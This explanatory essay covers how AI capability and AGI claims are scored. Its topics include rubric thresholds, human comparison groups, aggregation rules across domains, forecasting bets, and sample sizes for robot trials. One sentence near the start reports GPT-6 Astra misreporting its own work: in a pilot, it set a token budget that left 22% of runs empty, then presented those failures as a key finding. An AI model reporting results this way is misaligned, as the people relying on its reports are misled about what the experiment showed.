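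The research group Epoch AI has published both kinds of result for its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, emphasise that a model must score 100% before Epoch can hand over a task, and that "a 65% score is still a failed task".

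*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. With partial credit, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, so Fable 5.2 would pass an 80% requirement even though it finished no tasks to that standard.

An average score of 82% is consistent with finishing no tasks. If a rubric had ten items and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Some items are also much harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding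 about the models it was testing. A mistake like that can ruin a report even if it lowers the rubric score by only a few points.

The zero also depends on which tasks are on the list. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch had kept it, the count of finished tasks might well have been above zero.

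A tester can also choose a rule that is stricter than an average but looser than full completion. *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, describes a test based on 322 real freelance jobs, for which the marketplace Upwork had experts sort each job's acceptance criteria into critical, important, optional and pitfalls. An agent can't make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting optional ones. For a household robot, "no broken plates" could be critical and "cutlery sorted by type" optional. This rule is closer than a plain average to how customers judge work, provided the tester sorts the criteria before seeing any results.

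### Time, money and human help

Few owners would count it as a success if a robot took nine hours to clear the table, so the tester needs a time limit. The limit will affect some systems more than others. In simulations by OpenAI on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably cut off many of Sol's attempts and widen the gap between their scores.

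Cost matters most when the tester allows several attempts. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a widely used set of benchmarks. Five attempts at that price would cost about $133. A pass@5 score can therefore show that a model can do a job without showing that anyone would pay for it to do so. For a claim about economic usefulness, the tester could count a task as done only if the attempts and the time spent checking them cost less in total than a person would charge.

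Human help can raise a score without any change in the AI. In an earlier test using tasks from its own work, Epoch AI counted a task as completed if the result was good enough to use in practice. The AI had to work alone on all but one task, where it received two rounds of comments. Such comments are normal in an office, but a person who explains exactly what is wrong may have done the hardest part of the work.

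Some studies deliberately measure the person and the AI together. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which made it 1.8 times as fast.

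That figure is useful to a research manager, but we can't convert it into a share of tasks that the AI covers. If the tester credited the AI with everything the AI and its user achieved together, even a useless assistant would cover every task its user could do alone. Wang's formula avoids this by limiting people to giving instructions. A tester who allows more should record how many minutes of help each task needed, so that readers can distinguish a robot that asks where the plates go from one that needs an operator to guide its arm.

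### As good as whom?

Many tests define success by comparison with people, so the result can depend on which people are chosen. In Hong's results for Epoch, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. Epoch doesn't count the data centre analysis as covered, but a company that usually hires contractors for this work would.

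The comparison also affects METR's time horizons, which are measured in human time. The professionals METR pays have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. Someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. If that person needed only 30 minutes for tasks that take METR's professionals two hours, a two-hour horizon would be a 30-minute horizon when measured in that person's time. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its human times, so the people in the comparison count as succeeding 100% of the time, while the AI needs a success rate of only 50% or 80%.

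Experts fail too, and a tester can easily set a pass mark that they would miss. In Mantell and Stewart's results for the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. Those players would pass at the hardest difficulty if the pass mark were 80% but fail if it were 90%. A tester who wants to know whether AI matches people should therefore give people the same test, with the same number of attempts, instead of assuming that they would score 100%.

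A comparison with the median worker is easier to pass than one with an expert, and a comparison with a team can be harder than either. Suppose three people can each do 60% of the tasks on a list, independently of one another. About 94% of the tasks can then be done by at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as pass@3. An AI that does 80% would outperform each member but cover less than the team as a whole. The comparison should match the claim being made. An AI meant to replace one employee should be compared with one employee, while a claim that AI can run a company without staff needs a comparison with everyone who works there.

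## How do definitions of AGI combine results across domains?

AI systems are usually much better at some kinds of work than at others, so a definition of AGI needs both a standard for each task and a rule for combining uneven results. The choice of rule can determine which of two systems looks closer to AGI.

### Two systems and a bar of 80

Suppose a tester scores two systems from 0 to 100 in ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and vision, and sets the threshold at 80. One system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The other scores 79 in all ten.

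| Rule | Lopsided system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81 | 79 |
| Share of domains at 80 or above | 90% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 |
| Minimum | 0 | 79 |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes it zero.

The lopsided system passes on the mean because its nine good domains are each ten points above the bar, and this 90-point surplus outweighs the 80-point shortfall. It also passes if the definition requires 80% of domains to reach the bar. The even system fails under every rule, but would pass under all of them with one more point in each domain.

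Counting the domains a system passes treats a failing score of 79 the same as a score of 0. The geometric mean is more lenient than it looks, because it penalizes a low score heavily only when that score is near zero. If the lopsided system improved from 0 to 28 in its worst domain, its geometric mean would reach 80. The minimum doesn't let high scores make up for a low one, but it depends on how the tester divides the domains. If the tester merged the domain scored 0 with one scored 90 and averaged them, the minimum would rise from 0 to 45.

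### A percentile on "most" tasks

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI use a version of the counting rule. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks they do that well. An Emerging AGI, the lowest level, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. An Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional AGI the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone.

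The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare an AI's English writing only with writing by literate, fluent English speakers. The definition requires the ability to learn new skills, but physical tasks are optional. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of September 2023 at the Emerging level because they were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at the majority of tasks.

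The framework doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". Morris and colleagues mention 90% as a possible threshold but don't adopt it. They expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Elsewhere they suggest that passing a majority of the tasks in a future benchmark, including tasks that testers add later, would be enough for practical purposes. That standard could be much lower, since 51% is a majority.

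This gap can change which system ranks higher. Suppose the scores in the two-system example are percentiles of skilled adults on ten tasks. If a system must reach a level on 90% of tasks, the lopsided system is an Expert AGI and the even system is Competent. If it must reach that level on all ten, the even system is still Competent, but the lopsided one drops to Emerging at best.

The levels also divide generality into only two categories, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses several levels of generality for AI agents, which avoids a single cut-off.

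### Requiring every domain to pass

Some of the same DeepMind researchers later proposed reporting a profile with no total. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties. They would give the same tests to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty. Many of the tests don't exist yet, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition.

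They describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as able to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not necessarily for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would outperform only one person in 1,024 on all ten. People who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but probably still well below half. For the same reason, few people would be above the median on all ten faculties.

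The problem nearly disappears at the 99th percentile, which Burnell and colleagues also discuss. At most 1% of people would outperform a system at that level on each faculty, so at most 10% would outperform it on at least one of the ten. The system would therefore match or outperform at least 90% of people on all ten.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the system must pass a separate threshold in every family. Adding a set of tests can lower a system's score but never raise it, so a developer can't hide a weakness by adding easy tests. But a single faulty test could keep a very capable system from reaching the level.

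### An average of ten abilities

In October 2025, 33 researchers proposed a definition that does combine domain scores into a total. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests are related. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

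| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Other rules for combining the same results give much lower scores. GPT-5 scores at least eight out of ten in only three of the ten domains, so its coverage at an 80% threshold is 30%. Its lowest domain score is zero, because it could not retain new information from one session to the next. Newer models have replaced both systems, so the 57% score describes GPT-5, not the state of AI in late 2026.

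The choice between these rules doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under this definition. Each domain is worth at most ten points, so a total of 100 requires full marks in every domain, which also puts the minimum and the geometric mean at their highest. The choice does matter for partial scores and for anyone who uses the scale with a lower threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a kind of amnesia, unable to store any long-term memories, could still score 90%, so they recommend publishing each domain's score alongside the total.

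Hendrycks and colleagues also object to workarounds that make an AI look more general than it is. For example, developers often put a long history or an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model can't store what it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and expect it to fail on tasks that take weeks. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools. An AI with good external notes might therefore have a serious memory deficit by Hendrycks's definition and little or none by Burnell's, just as the same model scored differently under the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

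### Should strengths make up for gaps?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a plain average of the ten domains gives too much credit to lopsided systems. His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGIₚ = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains and sᵢ is the score in domain i. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, becomes the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati's coherence score is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

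AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". Fourati applied the formula to the domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Model | Mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati's mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues give. In the two-system example, the even system has a coherence score of 79, because equal scores have the same average whatever p is. The lopsided system has a coherence score of about 34.

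GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of a full score, which gives a mean of 16. A floor of one thousandth would give 31, and a floor of one billionth would give 8. The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor, and would be about 22 with a true zero.

Fourati mainly argues that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning uses working memory, and lasting learning needs long-term storage, so a serious weakness in one ability limits what a system can do with the others. Engineers find that the weakest component can likewise limit a complex machine. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree and compare an AI to an engine with several defective parts.

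This is a good argument against reading 58% as "more than halfway to AGI", but it doesn't show that every gap should lower the score so much. A person born deaf could score zero for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean zero. That wouldn't mean the person lacks general intelligence. A gap in memory storage is probably more damaging because more tasks rely on memory, but Fourati's formula treats the two gaps identically.

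The formula is also very sensitive to small differences near zero. Hendrycks and colleagues list GPT-5's memory storage as 0% in their table but describe current models as "near 0%" in their discussion. If GPT-5's true score were 1%, the arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point, while the geometric mean would jump from 16 to 39. Scores in whole points out of ten are much too coarse to distinguish 0% from 1%.

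Fourati also supports the coherence score by comparing results with other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to its mean of 58%. But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test hearing or long-term memory, so there is little reason for its scores to match the coherence score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, but nobody could infer from that alone that the model's ten abilities are nearly complete and balanced.

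Fourati also applies the formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, using scores that Google published for four models in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest coherence score, 67%, and the highest arithmetic mean, 72%. The choice of mean changes the order of two lower-scoring models. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (about 40% against 42%). Much of the reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%.

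### When do scores support a general claim?

Both models also scored below 2% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. Most people would do badly on these too, so a low score isn't evidence that a model lacks a basic human ability. But the geometric mean penalises the low score in the same way as a failure to remember yesterday's conversation.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, July 2026) separates this problem of scale from two others that people tend to confuse with it. Before treating a total score as evidence of general ability, an evaluator should ask whether the scores share a scale, whether strengths in some domains may offset weaknesses in others for the purpose at hand, and whether the result supports the claim about untested cases.

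Scoring every test from 0 to 100 doesn't create a shared scale, because a five-point gain in law may be a much larger improvement than a five-point gain in arithmetic. Giving domains equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal influence either. If every model scores about 90 for knowledge but memory scores range from 0 to 100, memory will almost entirely determine the ranking.

Whether one ability may offset another depends on what the system is for. In Reynolds' main example, a law firm wants an AI to draft research memos for lawyers to review. The firm won't accept a citation to a source that doesn't exist, however good the rest of the memo is or however high the AI scores in mathematics. But it may be willing to trade a few minutes of a lawyer's time for a better draft. This makes the disagreement between the plain mean and the coherence score harder to settle in general, since a gap in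 hearing would disqualify an AI from transcribing interviews but not from checking written proofs.

Reynolds uses "projectibility" to mean whether a result supports a particular claim about untested cases. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding might have general ability, or it might only be good at short, self-contained questions in a familiar format. Both explanations predict the same scores, even if the tester adds more domains in the same format. To distinguish them, the tester has to change the format or sample the work that the claim is about.

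Studies of AI models give mixed support for treating their abilities as one general quantity. Reynolds cites work by Ilić and Gignac, who examined 591 models on 12 tests and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others. But in Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, the share of variation explained by a single factor fell from 92% in 2023–2024 to 64% after reasoning models appeared. A total score that summarised older models well may therefore summarise newer ones poorly. Jung and colleagues found that ranking models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires didn't reproduce their ranking by behaviour, and that for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

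Separate studies can also have good results and still miss a serious defect. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Neither study tests for missing cases. If the application overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the drafts, a fifth of the final memos will have a serious defect.

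Reynolds acknowledges that existing theories of test validity already accommodate these points, and offers a procedure for checking them. The firm in the example could skip the question of general legal ability and test the application on its own requests. A coverage threshold has the same advantage over a definition of AGI if it specifies its tasks and settings, because the tester can sample directly from what the claim covers. No finite set of tests can be drawn this way for an unrestricted claim of generality.

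### Definitions that leave the rule out

Many popular claims about AGI don't specify how to combine results. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines definitions that require an AI to outperform people across cognitive tasks, and finds that they don't specify which tests to use, how to aggregate the results or what counts as success. Someone who wants to announce AGI can therefore choose all three after seeing the results.

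The paper rates an example of each type of definition as high, partial or low on five criteria, including whether people could agree on the outcome of a test and whether the definition specifies whom to compare the AI with. The example of the outperform-people type rates low on four criteria and partial on one. OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", rates partial on all five. DeepMind's levels do well on generality but rate only partial on testability, because no finished set of tests exists. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues rates high on testability, though Aguilera Briones notes that they still had to choose the weights and the aggregation rule.

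Aguilera Briones illustrates the effect with the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many individual tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeds only under the outperform-people definition, and only with a favourable choice of tasks. It fails under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires AI to match the adult in all ten domains. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree.

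### Rules with something at stake

Forecasting questions and bets need more definite rules, because someone eventually has to decide who was right. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI to pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. As Longterm Wiki quotes the question, the AI must also have a mean accuracy of 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.

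Requiring both a floor of 75% in every subject and an average of 90% avoids the main weakness of each. A system could meet only the average by scoring 100% in nine tenths of the subjects and zero in the rest, or only the floor by scoring 75% in every subject. Even with both requirements, a system could score only 75% in up to 40% of subjects if it scored 100% in the others.

The AI must meet every one of the other conditions, so the date depends on whichever it meets last. These conditions are more lenient about reliability. The Turing test and the model car each require only one successful demonstration, which is closer to pass@k than to an 80% success rate. In October 2025, the forecasters' estimate for meeting all the conditions was October 2033. By mid-March 2026, it had moved to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's stored copy of the question.

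A bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, uses a simple count. Under the terms they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 17%, but it predates the models of 2026.

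The count treats all ten tasks equally, although they vary greatly in difficulty. One reader commented that three of them (those involving Pulitzer-calibre writing, Oscar-calibre writing and Nobel-calibre science) are far beyond what most people can do. For Brundage to win, AI can fail at most two tasks, so it must do at least one of these three even if it does all the others. If the bet had required only seven tasks, he could have won without any of the three.

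The main condition refers to "AI systems" in the plural, which on its own could allow different systems to do different tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* records a stricter wording in Marcus's separate prediction for 2025, that no *single* system would solve more than four of the tasks. If one system can do five of the tasks and another can do the other five, AI systems can together do all ten, but neither system is very general.

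In their contract, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, according to a 2024 TechCrunch report cited by Hendrycks and colleagues. This rule adds up profit rather than scores, and it sets no minimum for any ability or kind of task. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Profit can also rise without any change in the AI's abilities, for example if the chips it runs on become cheaper.

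## How many tasks and settings must be tested?

A claim about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar homes covers far more tasks and homes than anyone can test, so a tester has to judge it from a sample. The sample can include too few tasks, too few homes, or too few attempts at each task in each home, and a large total number of attempts can hide any of these problems.

### Three sources of error

The five-home example at the start used ten attempts per cell, which is common in practice. Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 39 that gave the number of real-world trials behind each reported rate, 16 used ten trials. Another 19 tested a real robot but did not report the number of trials.

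Ten attempts are too few to tell a robot that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, the better robot fails 32% of the time and the worse one passes 17% of the time. Even ten failures in a row don't show that a robot can't do a task, as *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, points out. A robot with a 20% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

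More attempts don't help if there are too few tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports 1,080 test runs of AI agents on only 24 tasks, and warns that the runs "are not 1,080 independent problems". The result can also depend heavily on which tasks the tester chooses. In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the robot model π0.5 succeeded 28% of the time across 120 simulated tasks, but its success rate was 66% on tasks that involved counting and 10% on tasks that tested whether it understood how to use an object.

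Published error margins often leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on each of 26 engineering tasks and calculated the uncertainty in two ways. The interval based only on differences between runs was narrower than the one that also accounted for which tasks were chosen. A claim about engineering design in general should use the wider interval, because the narrower one applies only to those 26 tasks.

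The same problem arises with settings. *SiMDex* (2026), which trains robot hands partly on first-person videos of people, tested each task in two rounds with the same five object layouts. Its margins compare the two rounds, so they measure how repeatable the results are but not how much they would change with new layouts. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) used four test environments that were not in the training data. If a robot were tested in four randomly chosen environments and passed in all of them, we could be 95% confident only that it would pass in at least 47% of such environments.

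For the average success rate, we can write the contributions of all three sources as one sum. Suppose the tester draws n_T tasks and n_S homes at random and makes r attempts in every cell. The variance of the measured average is then approximately

σ_T²/n_T + σ_S²/n_S + σ_TS²/(n_T n_S) + σ_E²/(n_T n_S r)

The first two terms come from differences between tasks and between homes. The third comes from particular combinations of task and home, such as when a robot that usually folds laundry well fails to do so in one home. The last comes from chance differences between attempts in the same cell, and is the only term that more attempts per cell can reduce. If the claim covers only the tasks on the list, the first term disappears.

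The table below assumes an average success rate of 70%, with standard deviations of 15 percentage points between tasks, 15 between homes and 20 for particular combinations of task and home. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

| Tasks | Homes | Attempts per cell | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
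| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 4.9 points |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 1,024 | 4.0 points |

Doubling the number of attempts in the same cells barely improves the precision of the average. The last design gives the most precise average, but one attempt per cell is far too few to tell which cells reach the 80% pass mark. A tester who wants to count covered cells therefore needs several attempts in each one, as well as many tasks and homes.

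### Why more attempts can't replace more homes

Attempts in the same home tend to succeed or fail together because they share its lighting, furniture and clutter. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each home and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same home. We can also think of ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between homes. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, uses the same formula for repeated trials of one task. It divides the total number of trials by the design effect to find how many independent trials would be equally informative.

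Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the tester makes 30 attempts in each of ten homes. The design effect is 9.7, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 31 independent ones. Making 300 attempts per home would raise the total to 3,000, but these would be equivalent to only about 33 independent ones. More attempts in the same ten homes can never raise that number above 33.3, the number of homes divided by ρ. If the tester instead spread the original 300 attempts over 30 homes, they would be equivalent to about 81 independent ones.

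In the five-home example, ρ is about 0.11, mostly because the robot did so badly in home E. We therefore learn about as much about homes in general from the robot's 250 attempts as we would from one attempt in each of 39 homes. This estimate is rough because five homes are also too few to measure ρ well.

Adding a home to the test costs more than adding an attempt, so the cheapest design may use several attempts per home. If adding a home costs as much as C attempts, the best number of attempts per home for estimating an average is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ). When C is 100 and ρ is 0.3, this is about 15, after which the money is better spent on another home.

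Trials can also depend on each other when a robot's actions in one affect later ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates factory work in which the robot does one job after another and nobody resets the scene. A part that it drops during the first job may still be in the way during the tenth. Ten failures caused by one dropped part shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend calculating uncertainty at the level of the task, run or site when trials are related in this way. They add that if results vary mainly between sites, adding sites may be more useful than adding training runs of the same model.

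### How many homes are enough?

On the setting-first reading, each home either passes or fails, and the claim is that at least 80% pass. For now, we assume that the tester chooses the homes at random and classifies every one correctly.

If just under 80% of all homes would pass, the chance that 14 randomly chosen homes all pass is about 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Fourteen passes out of 14 therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. Thirteen out of 13 narrowly miss, because the chance is 5.5%. A tester who wants to allow some failures needs more homes:

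| Failures allowed | Homes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 37 |

With 30 homes, the number in a trial by the robot maker Figure, a tester needs at least 28 passes to show that the threshold is met, and 19 or fewer to show with the same confidence that it is not. Results from 20 to 27 passes are inconclusive, including 24 (exactly 80%) and 27 (90%).

Undecided results will be common. A robot that works in 90% of homes has only a 41% chance of passing in at least 28 of 30 homes. One that works in 70% of homes has a 27% chance of passing in 19 or fewer, and otherwise its result is almost certainly undecided. The tester would need about 80 homes to give the first robot an 80% chance of showing that it meets the threshold.

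When the result is inconclusive, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. With 25 passes out of 30, the robot fails if its maker has to show that the threshold is met, but passes if a critic has to show that it isn't. The tester should assign the burden of proof before the trial, based on the consequences of wrongly passing or wrongly failing the robot.

### The trouble with ten-task tests

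A tester can also misclassify individual homes. Suppose the robot can do exactly 75% of tasks in every home, so no home meets an 80% requirement. The tester draws ten tasks at random in each home and passes the home if the robot does at least eight. The chance of eight or more successes is 53%, so the tester would wrongly pass about half the homes.

This error can also work against the robot. If it can do 85% of tasks in every home, all homes qualify, but it would pass the ten-task test in only 82% of them. The robot would then have about a 7% chance of passing in at least 28 of 30 homes.

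A short test makes homes look more different from one another than they are. Whether this changes the result depends on the share of homes the threshold requires. If a robot can do 75% of tasks in every home, but the test shows it reaching 80% in 53% of homes, the tester would probably still reject an 80/80 claim, because 53% is well below 80%. But if the threshold were 80% of tasks in half of homes, the tester might well wrongly report that the robot had met it.

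Raising the passing score isn't a good solution. If the tester requires ten out of ten, a home where the robot can do 75% of tasks passes only 6% of the time, but one where it can do 90% passes only 35% of the time. Testing 100 tasks in every home would be expensive, and with a passing score of 80, a home where the robot can do 75% of tasks would still pass about 15% of the time.

A hierarchical model makes better use of short tests. It treats each home's true share of tasks as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the results together. If the true share is 75% in every home, chance alone will give ten-task scores a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the observed scores vary no more than this, the model will estimate that the homes barely differ and that almost none reach 80%.

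If the scores instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, a little over half the variance reflects real differences between homes. The model then moves each home's score a little under halfway towards the average. If the average is 75%, a home that scored 90% gets an estimate of about 83%. The tester should calculate the share of homes above 80% from the estimated distribution rather than from these adjusted scores, which vary less than the true ones. That share still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a handful of homes is too few to confirm it.

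### Tolerance intervals

To answer a question about 80% of homes, testers can use a tolerance interval but not a confidence interval for the average home. A tolerance interval is a range that, with a stated level of confidence, contains at least a stated share of the population.

For a coverage threshold, the tester needs only a lower bound. With 14 randomly chosen homes, the lowest score is a suitable bound, because there is at least a 95% chance that 80% or more of all homes would score at least as high. With 22 homes the tester can use the second-lowest score, and with 30 homes the third-lowest. These sample sizes match the table above because the reasoning is the same.

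With this method, the tester doesn't have to reduce each home to a pass or fail. Suppose the third-lowest score among 30 homes is 72%. The tester can report with 95% confidence that the robot scores at least 72% in at least 80% of homes. This is a cautious estimate of one point on the coverage curve, and it is more useful than reporting only that the robot missed 80/80. If each score comes from a ten-task test, though, the bound applies to scores on such tests. It will usually be lower than a bound on the true share of tasks the robot can do in each home, because chance pushes the lowest scores down.

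### What limits a test of AI agents?

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps testers decide whether to add attempts, tasks or settings. The tester first specifies the claim, then separates the variation that matters to it from the variation that adds measurement error. The variance formula for tasks and homes is an example.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Their equivalent of a home is the scaffold, another name for the harness. They measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1:

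reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MS²/n_S + σ_E²/(n_T n_S))

The numerator is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. In the denominator, σ_MT² measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and σ_MS² measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. The last term covers the remaining variation. As the number of tasks n_T grows, the σ_MT² term and the last term shrink to zero, but σ_MS²/n_S stays the same.

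Nine of the benchmarks came from one leaderboard that had tried only two or three scaffolds on each. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the leaderboard's model rankings by at most 0.097. One benchmark has 307 tasks and two scaffolds, so adding another scaffold would probably improve reliability more than adding another hundred tasks. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a ranking across different kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75.

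Reliability also depends on what the tester is ranking. It was at least 0.935 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. These leaderboards are therefore much more reliable for a company choosing a finished product than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general.

These figures are about rankings, and a coverage threshold is harder to test. If a scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking doesn't change, so the formula leaves that effect out. But the same drop could take a system from 85% to 75% and make it fail an 80% requirement. A threshold test therefore has to include such differences in the error, as the formula for homes does.

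### Which homes?

All these calculations assume that the tester draws homes at random from a stated population. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explicitly defines a robot's performance as an average over a distribution of environments, from which the tester draws independently. Many robot trials instead use a convenience sample, such as the homes of employees or of volunteers near the laboratory.

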